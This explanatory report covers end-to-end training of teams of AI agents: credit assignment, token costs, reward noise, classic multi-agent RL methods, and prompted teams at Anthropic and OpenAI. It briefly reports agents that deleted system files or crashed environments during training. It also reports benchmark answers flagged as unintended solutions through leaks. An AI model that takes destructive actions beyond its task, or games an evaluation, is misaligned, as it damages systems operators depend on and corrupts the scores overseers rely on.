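# When groups of AI agents get trained end to end: obstacles, incentives and forecasts

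## What it means to train a group of agents end to end

End-to-end training of a group of AI agents means adjusting the models behind all its members based on how good the group's finished work is. Developers already train single models on the results of each model's own work, a practice that produced the "reasoning" models of 2024 and 2025. For most teams of agents, a developer trains one model without teammates, then runs several copies of it and writes instructions for dividing the job. In 2026, some developers began training the members as a team.

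### Agents, harnesses and swarms

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to search the web or run a program, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the result and writes its next request. This repeats until the task is finished. The harness also supplies the tools and sets the limits on time and tokens. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together, so a better harness alone can raise the score.

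A swarm, or team, is several agents working on one task at the same time, each with its own context, meaning the text it has read and written so far. The harness of a team also carries messages between the agents and often gives them shared files. Many teams have a coordinator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines their results. But in *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) run copies of one model with no leader or assigned roles, and any copy can message any other at any point. Terms for these groups are not settled, and alignment researchers at Anthropic call them "AI organizations". They note that nearly all safety research so far has been on agents one at a time.

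The agents in a team often run on the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These weights define an agent's policy, its rule for choosing the next action. Apart from chance, two agents with the same policy behave differently only because their contexts differ. For example, one has instructions to write the code, while the other has instructions to test it and an hour of test logs. An update based on one role's work therefore changes the policy of every other role too, as *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains.

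### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the weights so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout, or episode. An outcome reward is a score for the final result alone. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books flights, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, regardless of what the agent says in its closing message.

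A raw score means little without something to compare it with, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. The usual remedy is to let the model attempt the same problem several times and compare the attempts with each other. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, took 16 attempts per question, with rewards for a correct final answer and a proper format and none for the reasoning in between. Each attempt then has an advantage:

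A = (R − mean R) / standard deviation of R

R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the attempts at that problem. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in an attempt if the advantage A is positive and lowers it if A is negative, by an amount that grows with the size of A. Each token contributes A times the gradient of its log-probability to the update, and practical versions also limit how far one update can go. All tokens in an attempt get the same A, including those in the wrong turns of a good attempt.

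The group comparison is attractive because it is simpler than proximal policy optimization, an older method that needs a second network to predict how well an attempt will go. Zhang (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that the group comparison makes this network unnecessary.

### A team as the unit compared

The formula also applies to teams, except that R becomes the whole team's reward. Jha and colleagues sample eight independent team attempts per problem and assign each attempt's advantage to every token the team's members wrote in it. Tool results and incoming messages serve only as context for the agent that reads them, because that agent did not write them.

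Suppose a team of three agents attempts one programming problem eight times, starting afresh each time. The reward is 1 if the program passes a test suite and 0 if it fails, and two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Every agent therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73 for each of the two attempts that passed and (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58 for each of the six that failed.

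In both winning teams and one losing team, the tester forwarded the exact error message to the coder. Adding up the advantages for this habit gives 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 ≈ +2.9, so the update strengthens it. In one winning team and three losing ones, an agent began by greeting all its teammates. Here the sum is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0, so the habit stays about where it was. (These sums treat each habit as a single action, whereas a real update works through the tokens that make it up.) The algorithm does this without anyone labeling which habit mattered. The method of Jha and colleagues assumes that updates will reinforce what separates successful teams from failed ones, while the effects of what both have in common cancel out.

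The greeting's effect cancels out only on average. If the greeting had happened to occur in both winning teams and two losing ones, its advantages would have summed to about +2.3, and the update would have strengthened a useless habit. An agent that wrote flawless code in a losing team gets the same −0.58 as its teammates, even if the team lost because the coordinator submitted the wrong file. Working out which agents' actions caused a result is called credit assignment, and a shared advantage relies on averaging over many attempts to do it. If all eight teams pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

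Training a team also requires a rule for setting its reward when several members submit answers. Jha and colleagues use the best outcome any member reached. They argue that a sum would make large teams worth more just for their size, and that an average would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then debate toward a consensus.

### The baseline: best-of-N

A team of eight agents uses up to eight times the computation of one, so it may beat a single agent even if cooperation adds nothing. The fairer comparison is best-of-N, in which N agents attempt the same task without communicating and the best answer is kept.

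If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.2 and N = 8 that is 83%, so the baseline a cooperating team of eight has to beat is 83%, rather than a lone agent's 20%. When tasks have graded scores, the baseline is the expected best score of N attempts. In an example from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best is 5.4 (the mean) for one run drawn from these five, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five.

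This form of best-of-N needs a verifier, an automatic check that scores every answer. Many tasks don't have one, so a person or program has to pick among the N answers and will sometimes pick badly. For those tasks, the formula gives an upper limit on how well the separate agents can do. If the team has had extra training, then for a fair test the separate agents should also get a matching amount, as in Jha and colleagues' work.

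### Five degrees of training

Teams differ in how far training reaches into them.

1. Prompted models only. The developer takes general-purpose models and puts the whole organisation into prompts and harness code: who leads, who checks, when to report back. No weights change for the sake of agent work.
2. A singly trained agent placed in a team. Reinforcement learning has taught the model to use tools and carry long tasks through on its own, and the developer then runs many copies together. During training the model's reward never depended on a teammate.
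3. A trained coordinator with frozen subagents. Whole teams now run during training, but only the coordinator's weights change. The subagents run on a fixed copy of a model, and the coordinator's training treats their reports like any other tool result. The Chinese company Moonshot trained the swarm in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) this way.
4. All roles trained with separate credit. The weights behind every role change, and each role has a reward or signal of its own. In the simplest version the advantage formula applies role by role, so that coordinators compete with coordinators and searchers with searchers. The separate signals can come from a judge model, from a teacher model, or from an estimate of what the team would have scored had one agent acted differently.
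5. All agents trained on one shared reward. The team gets one number, and every token of every agent gets the same advantage, as in the worked example. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, train teams of up to nine agents like this.

Training is end to end if the team's final result updates the weights behind every agent. Of the five degrees, only separate credit and shared reward qualify. Training only the coordinator does not, and the Kimi report describes its own coordinator-only design as one that "deliberately avoids end-to-end co-optimization".

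Training is harder to classify as end to end when agents learn from separate signals. Sun and colleagues use the term for a method with three roles. The leader learns mostly from the team's success, and the agent that writes the answers learns from whether each answer is correct. The searchers learn from a frozen teacher model that scores their text token by token, so they are never graded directly on the final answer. The method still counts as end to end because all three roles share one set of weights, which the team's result changes through the leader. If the searchers had separate weights, it would not count, because they would learn only to imitate the teacher. Looser uses of the phrase are common. The forum post *how to train any multiagent systems end to end from ai* applies it to a set-up in which an off-the-shelf model acts as a coach and scores each action as it happens.

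The five degrees describe how far training reaches into the group, and a higher degree does not necessarily give a better team. Zhang's survey of methods published up to May 2026 finds that, among the regimes that train on team runs, coordinator-only training is the most common, takes the fewest resources and is the safest for credit assignment. However, the subagents never improve. Updating every agent together removes that limit but tends to be unstable unless the algorithm normalises each agent's rewards separately. Giving each role its own training signal and its own store of past attempts is the most flexible approach, but it takes the most engineering.

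Outsiders often cannot tell how far a commercial product's agents were trained together, because a well-run team of individually trained agents can look the same as a jointly trained one. Zhang notes that the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding products that run agents in parallel, describes how the agents are deployed but not whether coordination was a training target.

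### Three thresholds for "standard"

Predictions that team training will become standard can mean very different things, so it helps to fix three thresholds.

The lowest is the first release of one model that was trained end to end as a member of a team and that outsiders can use for general work. A small research model that solves one kind of puzzle does not count. The evidence has to concern the training, because a developer can build a team mode in the harness, such as the Agent Team mode that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, around a model that was trained alone.

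Common practice is a much higher bar. It requires most leading developers, meaning companies with models at or near the frontier, to include end-to-end team training in the training of their main models, even if only as a small share. This threshold is also the hardest to check, because it depends on what several secretive companies choose to publish, and their silence is weak evidence either way.

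At the highest threshold, the swarm stage, developers train whole swarms of hundreds of agents on the outcome of their joint work. This training is a main stage of development, comparable to the reinforcement learning that single agents go through now. A company could meet the threshold for common practice with teams of four and still be far from the swarm stage.

### What moves developers, and what holds them back

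The obstacles developers face change from one degree to the next. Moving from singly trained agents to a trained coordinator means running entire teams inside the training loop, with every subagent using computation on every attempt. Training all the agents adds the problem of dividing credit among them. Zarov and colleagues list this among the obstacles they expected, along with getting a strong enough signal from one advantage spread over every token and the load that many simultaneous agents put on the machines that run the attempts.

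Training a group of agents may be worth these drawbacks because the group may get better results, and because agents working in parallel can finish sooner than one agent working alone. Jha and colleagues also argue that a hand-designed organisation is a fixed guess about how a team should work, and that in the field's history learned behaviour has repeatedly overtaken behaviour designed by hand. They argue that reasoning models improved most by learning from checkable outcomes, and they expect the organisation of agents to improve in the same way.

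The argument for joint training is good, but prompting is easier. A developer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, and a prompted team can improve whenever its underlying model does, without any joint training. The case for joint training therefore depends heavily on why today's teams fall short. If the individual agents are too weak, ordinary single-agent training will fix much of the problem. If capable agents duplicate each other's work, withhold information a teammate needs or pass on reports that nobody uses, better prompts may help for a while, but the case for joint training is much stronger.

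## Why long episodes with many agents are costly and noisy to learn from

Training a team end to end takes thousands of complete team attempts, and each attempt ends in a single score. Adding agents increases the compute each attempt needs and makes it harder to tell from the score what any one agent did well. Long tasks cause both problems even for an agent working alone.

### Counting the tokens

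The amount of text behind one update of the weights is a simple product:

tokens per update = problems × attempts per problem × agents × tokens per agent

If, for illustration, each update uses 64 problems, 8 attempts per problem and 50,000 tokens per agent per attempt, one agent needs 64 × 8 × 50,000 = 25.6 million tokens per update, and a team of nine needs 230.4 million. Over 500 updates, the totals are 12.8 billion and 115.2 billion tokens.

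The factor of nine applies if every teammate works for as long as the lone agent would. If nine agents split the job perfectly, each would write a ninth as much, and the team would use no more compute than one agent. Real teams use more, because every member has to read the task and its teammates' messages, and some members repeat each other's work.

The product also counts each token once, but an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every turn (one request and the model's reply). If each of 20 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 40,000 tokens long, but a trainer that treats every request as a separate sample processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework from Alibaba that merges a request into a later one that begins with the same text. On AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use tools,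 merging made weight updates 6.25 times faster on average. This removes repetition within one agent's history, but nine agents with different contexts still leave at least nine histories to process.

### The noise in a shared reward

A simple model shows how a shared reward adds noise. Suppose N identical agents share one policy, and the team's reward is the sum of their separate, independent contributions:

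R = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N

Let s₁ be the change to the weights that would make agent 1's actions more likely, s₂ the same for agent 2, and so on. With a shared reward, one attempt contributes this to the update:

g = (R − mean R) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

Multiplying this out gives N² products, each pairing one agent's contribution with one agent's actions. In N of them, both belong to the same agent. These products contain the signal, because good actions tend to go with good contributions. If each averages m, the total signal is N × m. The other N² − N products pair one agent's actions with a teammate's good or bad luck. They average zero, so they add only noise.

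If each of the N² products varies by about v, and they are nearly uncorrelated, the total noise is √(N²) × v = N × v. The signal-to-noise ratio is then m/v, the same as for one agent. An attempt by nine agents is therefore as informative as an attempt by one, but uses nine times as many tokens.

Averaging over K attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √K. With the same number of tokens, a team of N agents makes only K/N attempts, so its ratio is worse by a factor of √N. In the example above, 25.6 million tokens are enough for 512 attempts by one agent or about 57 by a team of nine, so the team's ratio is three times worse. To match the single agent's ratio, the team also needs 512 attempts, which take 230.4 million tokens, nine times as many.

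The whole penalty comes from sharing the reward. If each agent's actions were paired only with its own contribution, the noise would be √N × v, and the better signal-to-noise ratio would exactly offset the extra tokens. In this model, perfect credit assignment would therefore cut the tokens needed by a factor of N, and no method could save more.

The penalty is larger if every agent has its own weights. Agent 1's update then includes only s₁, with a signal of m and noise of about √N × v, so a team attempt is less informative about agent 1 than a solo attempt. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that the extra variance due to teammates has an upper limit proportional to N − 1. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also finds that this variance grows roughly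 linearly with the number of teammates if each adds a similar amount.

Agents' contributions often do not simply add together. Suppose a task needs nine parts and each agent gets its part right 80% of the time. Only 13% of teams pass, and any one agent's work affects the result only when the other eight all succeed, which happens 17% of the time. Jha and colleagues use the best member's result as the team's reward, which can cause the opposite problem, where nearly every team passes. If each of nine agents would pass independently 30% of the time, 96% of teams pass, and one agent's work matters only in the 6% of attempts where the other eight all fail. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a proof that the probability that an update goes in the right direction can fall exponentially as the number of agents grows.

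The assumption of independence, on the other hand, can make team training look worse than it is. When a tester clearly describes a bug, the coder's next edit becomes more valuable, so clear reporting may affect the reward more than anything either agent does separately. A larger effect is easier to detect in the noise. An agent that trains alone, however many attempts it makes, also gets no information about when to message a teammate or how much to tell it. The √N penalty therefore compares team and solo training only on skills that an agent could practise alone.

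### At most one bit per attempt

A pass/fail reward also limits how much information an attempt can provide. If a fraction p of attempts pass, the result of one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the attempts pass. It is 0.81 bits if two in eight pass and 0.29 bits if one in twenty does. The length of the attempt does not appear in the formula.

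In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives its one bit. Ord guesses that agent tasks that take people about an hour and a half use a million tokens, which puts the information available per unit of computation at around a millionth of that in pre-training. In the example of nine agents with 50,000 tokens each, a single bit has to guide the behaviour of all nine across 450,000 tokens.

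Ord gives several reasons not to read too much into these numbers. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and actual learning may fall well short in both kinds of training. Graded rewards can carry more than one bit, although a model might extract only a few useful bits. Information also differs in value, because whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely does.

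Later results support this caution. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the company's model kept improving on very long tasks when training allowed contexts of up to a million tokens. Getting only one bit of information from each attempt has not stopped reinforcement learning on long tasks, but it helps explain why such training needs so many attempts.

Researchers disagree about the returns on this computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of use takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI responds in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on this and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. If Ord's estimate is roughly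 right, a ninefold rise in training cost is hard to justify unless the team learns something that single agents cannot.

### Classic ways to divide the credit

Researchers were dividing credit among teams of small neural networks, mostly in games, well before language-model agents existed. The most direct method is the difference reward, which compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had done something else:

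Dᵢ = R(actual actions) − R(same actions, except that agent i takes a default action)

In the additive model, the teammates' contributions cancel, leaving only agent i's. This is the perfect credit assignment that would remove the √N penalty.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that each agent's difference reward requires another simulation. For a team of nine, that can mean nine reruns per attempt, or ten times the tokens, to remove a ninefold penalty. Reruns that start at the changed action use fewer tokens. But language models' outputs are random, so teammates might act differently in a rerun for reasons unrelated to the change. The method also needs a sensible default action, which is unclear for an agent whose actions are messages and edits. An empty message may be harmless in one task but ruin another. The choice of default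 was still a research topic in *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026).

Foerster and colleagues avoid the reruns with a method called COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. During training, a network called a critic sees everything that all the agents see and predicts the team's reward, Q, for any combination of actions. Agent i's advantage is the prediction for what it did, minus the average prediction over everything it might have done:

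Aᵢ = Q(actual actions) − Σₐ π(a) × Q(same actions, except that agent i takes a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent's policy assigns to action a. Suppose a tester forwards an error message 40% of the time. The critic predicts a reward of 0.5 if the tester forwards it and 0.2 if the tester stays silent. The average, weighted by the policy, is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, so forwarding gets an advantage of +0.18 and staying silent gets −0.12. Each prediction and the average assume the same actions by the teammates, so the tester no longer gets credit for staying silent when the team does well.

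Kuba and colleagues proved that after subtracting this average, their upper bound on the extra variance no longer depends on the number of agents. Noise from the agent's own choices remains, and it can be large if one agent can undo all its teammates' mistakes with a single action. COMA also suits agents with few possible actions, because its critic makes a separate prediction for each one. A language-model agent has too many possible messages to list, so a trainer would have to sample a few alternatives and score them with a critic that can judge messages for that task, which probably means another large model.

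A third approach, value factorisation, learns a value Qᵢ for each agent's actions, based only on what that agent can see, and combines these into a value for the team. The simplest version adds them up. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, allow any combination that meets one condition:

∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX combines the agents' individual values into a team value using a network whose weights are never negative, so a higher value for one agent never means a lower value for the team. Each agent can then pick the action with the highest individual value, and together these choices are also the best for the team.

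Rashid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. One agent first chooses between two branches. The safe branch always pays 7. The other pays 8 if both agents then pick action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A plain sum of the agents' values cannot fit those payoffs. In training, it estimated the outcome worth 8 at about 6.5, so the agents favoured the safe branch. QMIX can represent the payoffs because switching to B never hurts the team.

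But QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Two coders who must edit different files have this problem, because each should edit whichever file the other doesn't.

### Plain PPO on the team's reward

For several years, researchers expected methods like these to be necessary. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested a much simpler method on small battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit. They trained each agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO) as if it were alone. Every agent received the full team reward, its critic received only that agent's observations, and the agents shared their weights.

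This beat QMIX on three of the hardest maps and was competitive on several others. Clipping was essential. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set amount, here 20%, in one update. Lowering the learning rate did not have the same benefit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping helps because it suppresses the most damaging updates while each agent's teammates are also changing.

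Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. They tested independent PPO and a version whose critic sees information from the whole team. Neither version divides the reward among agents, yet both did at least as well as QMIX on most StarCraft maps with the same number of samples. The earlier study had reported a 0% win rate for PPO with a central critic on a map called "corridor", but Yu and colleagues got 100% or close to it. Implementation details can evidently matter more than the choice of credit scheme.

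Larger teams gained more from the central critic. On a map where 27 units face 30, PPO with a central critic won 93.8% of games, independent PPO 69.5% and QMIX 39.1%. The same pattern appeared in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. With two players, the independent version averaged 24.00 and the central one 23.89, but with five players the averages were 20.75 and 23.04. A critic that sees more can better predict the team's reward, which removes some of the noise without working out how much each agent contributed.

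Better credit assignment can still improve PPO. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimises the variance of each agent's update and added it to multi-agent PPO. This cut the variation in update size by two thirds on one StarCraft map, but by only about a tenth when six agents jointly controlled a simulated running robot.

There is some reason to expect the PPO result to carry over to language models. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that StarCraft is manageable because each battle unfolds over many steps, which can turn a hard problem of simultaneous coordination into a series of easier ones. Language-model agents also work over many steps, and they can tell each other what they plan to do. When training starts, they can already read instructions and do much of the work, whereas game-playing networks start from random behaviour.

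The economics are much less favourable for language models, however. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop machine with one graphics card, and on StarCraft they trained for up to 10 million steps. When attempts are that cheap, developers can make up for a lot of noise by running more of them. That is harder when one attempt takes 450,000 tokens from a large model. So the StarCraft result is good evidence that a shared reward can train a team, but we can learn little from it about whether developers can afford to train language models this way.

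The algorithms also differ, because the group comparison now common for language models has no critic. According to *Stronger Together* (2025), this comparison doesn't work for teams, because attempts are comparable only if they start from the same prompt, and prompts vary by role and turn. Comparing whole teams avoids this problem but keeps all the noise of giving every agent the same advantage. Researchers have since built several methods of assigning credit specifically for language-model teams.

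### Credit within one agent's long attempt

Credit is hard to assign even with a single agent, because its early and late decisions share one reward. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the natural unit of credit in a search agent's work. They trained a critic to predict success after every token and examined 2,048 attempts containing 16,323 turns. In the median attempt, 89.5% of the variance in the critic's predictions was between turns rather than within them. The predicted chance of success changed mostly when a search result or other new information arrived.

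Their method therefore assigns credit mainly by turn. If V is the critic's prediction at the start of a turn, the credit for turn t begins with the change it brought about:

δₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

For the last turn, the actual reward replaces the next prediction. A search that raises the predicted chance of success from 0.30 to 0.55 gets +0.25, even if the attempt later fails. Each turn also receives a discounted share of the changes that follow it, and smaller adjustments vary the credit among tokens within a turn. Ren and colleagues report consistent gains over strong alternatives on search, tool-use and automation tasks, with models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The idea could extend to teams by treating each message or tool call as a turn, but the critic would then have the harder task of estimating how one agent's message changes the whole team's chance of success.

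Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that training on outcomes alone can improve an agent's results without improving its individual steps. They compared the next actions a small model (Qwen3-4B) chose in the same situations before and after training. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of situations on a coding task and 42.8% on FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

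The trained model had improved mainly at recovering from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted an error just before the decision, it chose better in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when it had few turns. This is plausible for a method that gives every step in a successful attempt the same credit, since an attempt with a mistake and a good recovery gets as much credit as one with no mistake. A team trained this way might succeed more often and still waste a lot of its members' work.

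More precise credit helped only when the information behind it was good. In FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move, rewarding individual steps made the agent much more reliable under tight limits. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark where no such calculation is possible, two methods with finer credit did about as well as the simple group comparison. Most team tasks resemble BFCL in this respect, because nobody can calculate the exact value of a message to another agent.

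### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Long attempts also leave expensive hardware idle. In the simplest set-up, all the attempts for an update must finish before the weights change. Suppose 1% of agent runs take ten times as long as the rest. Among 512 single-agent attempts, the chance of at least one slow run is 1 − 0.99⁵¹² ≈ 99%, so slow runs delay nearly every update.

Teams make slow attempts more common. If a team finishes only when all nine members do, about 9% of team attempts contain a slow run. A group of eight attempts at one problem has a 51% chance of containing one, compared with 8% for a group of eight single agents. (This assumes that slow runs are independent. Agents that wait for each other's messages could do worse.)

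The usual remedy is asynchronous generation, where new attempts start as soon as old ones finish and the weights change while some attempts are still running. DeepSeek uses it for nearly all its reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three ways its engineers tried to keep the machines busy. Adding a full batch of attempts after each update made the training metrics swing sharply. Starting a new problem only when a whole group finished caused stalls, because one slow attempt could delay its group. The method they kept starts the next problem once enough individual attempts have finished, regardless of which groups they belong to.

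When enough results are in, the system pauses the unfinished attempts, saves their state, updates the weights and then resumes the attempts under the new weights. This largely solves the waiting problem but creates two others. Short attempts finish first, so they dominate the early batches and may teach the model to stop too soon. DeepSeek discards some of the early short ones and limits how many attempts from each dataset can run at once. Attempts can also become stale, meaning that older versions of the model wrote some or all of their tokens. Stale tokens show what an earlier version would have done, but the update is meant to improve the current one. DeepSeek limits the proportion of stale data and ignores the oldest tokens when it calculates an update.

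Staleness is probably harder to handle in a team. A trainer can ignore an old message when updating the agent that wrote it, but the agent's teammates have already read the message and acted on it, so their newer tokens reflect cooperation with an outdated version of the model. The bias towards short attempts is also a concern, because teams whose agents consult each other at length would tend to finish last.

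AgentJet avoids changing the weights in the middle of an attempt. When an update is due, it stops accepting new attempts and lets the current ones finish, so slow attempts still cause some waiting. Developers can choose among five rules for when an update is due. Three depend on the number of finished attempts, the number of problems with a full group of attempts, or the number of full groups whose attempts earned different rewards. The other two wait for a signal from all the machines running the agents, or from any one of them. The third rule avoids updating on groups where all attempts passed or all failed, but it takes more attempts to fill a batch.

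Fu and colleagues also separate the machines that train the model from those that run the agents, because agents depend on browsers, databases and outside services that often fail. In many older frameworks, one such failure can crash the whole training run. DeepSeek has to contain the agents themselves, some of which deleted system files or crashed their environments during training. It ran millions of these isolated environments at once, and it counts a crash as a failed attempt. In a team with a shared workspace and reward, the same rule would penalise all nine agents for one member's crash.

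## Large teams run by prompting at Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer who runs a team of agents by prompting, without updating their weights, avoids the cost and noise of training on whole-team attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI have achieved a lot with such teams and have not disclosed training them jointly. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

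### Anthropic's research system

Claude's Research feature answers questions that take a lot of searching. A lead agent analyses the question, makes a plan and starts several subagents, which search in parallel with separate contexts. Another agent adds the citations. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, a team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as its subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research test. Teams did especially well on questions that split into many separate searches, such as finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

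Anthropic mostly credits the amount of text the agents could process. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did. A team can process more text because a single agent eventually fills its context, while each subagent starts with an empty context and returns only its findings.

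This explanation doesn't show how much the agents gained from cooperating. Anthropic reports that an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many as a single agent. The matching best-of-N baseline would be the best report from four separate Opus 4 agents. They might well do worse than the team, since each would have to find every board member by itself, but the 90.2% figure does not measure this comparison.

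When the agents worked together badly, the engineers mostly rewrote the prompts. For example, early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so the engineers added instructions on how much effort to put into each kind of question. The article covers the prompts, tools and tests, but not whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 to work in teams.

### Later teams of Claude agents

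Anthropic has since tested several models on BrowseComp, both as a single agent and as a team. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 come from its system card, the report Anthropic publishes when it releases a model. R&D World (2026) compiled the other scores from a later system card.

| Model | One agent | Team | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
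| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

The team's lead grew from 2.8 to 5.3 percentage points even though the single agent also improved. Better models may be better at delegating. Anthropic may also have improved the harness, given the later teams more tokens, or trained the later models for teamwork. The scores fit all of these explanations.

Shortcuts explain little of the gap between the Opus 4.6 team and the single agent. An improved check flagged 11 of the team's answers as unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the team still got 8 right. For the single agent, Anthropic marked 3 newly flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered its score by only 0.24 points.

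In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 extended such tests to teams of 100 agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, shows how hard it is to find out whether a model also trained in a team. The card has a whole section of multi-agent tests but describes the training in less than a page. Anthropic first trained the model on a mix of public, private and synthetic data, then trained it to act on the values in Claude's "constitution", a document about how the model should behave. The description mentions neither teamwork nor coding, and Anthropic reports some of the model's largest gains in coding, so the omission of teamwork is almost no evidence about whether the training included it.

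Anthropic's models behave differently in teams from one version to the next. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists multi-agent tasks among the areas where the model differs from Opus 5 and recommends prompts and harness patterns to deal with the differences. Training for teamwork could have caused this change, but so could any other training that affected how the model plans or reports on its work.

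### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed the AI agents that worked on the proof. A formal check in the programming language Lean confirmed it.

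OpenAI divided its agents into groups and let each agent communicate only within its group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and succeeded about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion output tokens. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, though the totals may include other groups that worked on the problem. Unless the messages were very long, the agents used far more tokens on their own work than on communicating.

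OpenAI's researchers made many of the large decisions by hand:

- They chose the problems. The project began on September 1, after they heard rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and at first it covered all the open ones.
- They gave different groups different versions of the question. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.
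- They added easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours.
- They then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in those agents' prompts.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof received this guidance.
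- They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available during the project.

The researchers, with help from Codex, did much of the coordination. They divided up the problem, moved effort to where it looked most promising and passed ideas between groups. OpenAI does not explain how the thousands of agents within a group divided their work. It also reports no comparison with 10,000 agents that could not communicate, so the effect of the agents' messages is unknown.

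OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the model for teamwork. It started training this model on August 28, only four days before the project began, but it doesn't describe the tasks in that training or what earlier models had learned. The agents may have had a lot of practice working in teams or none.

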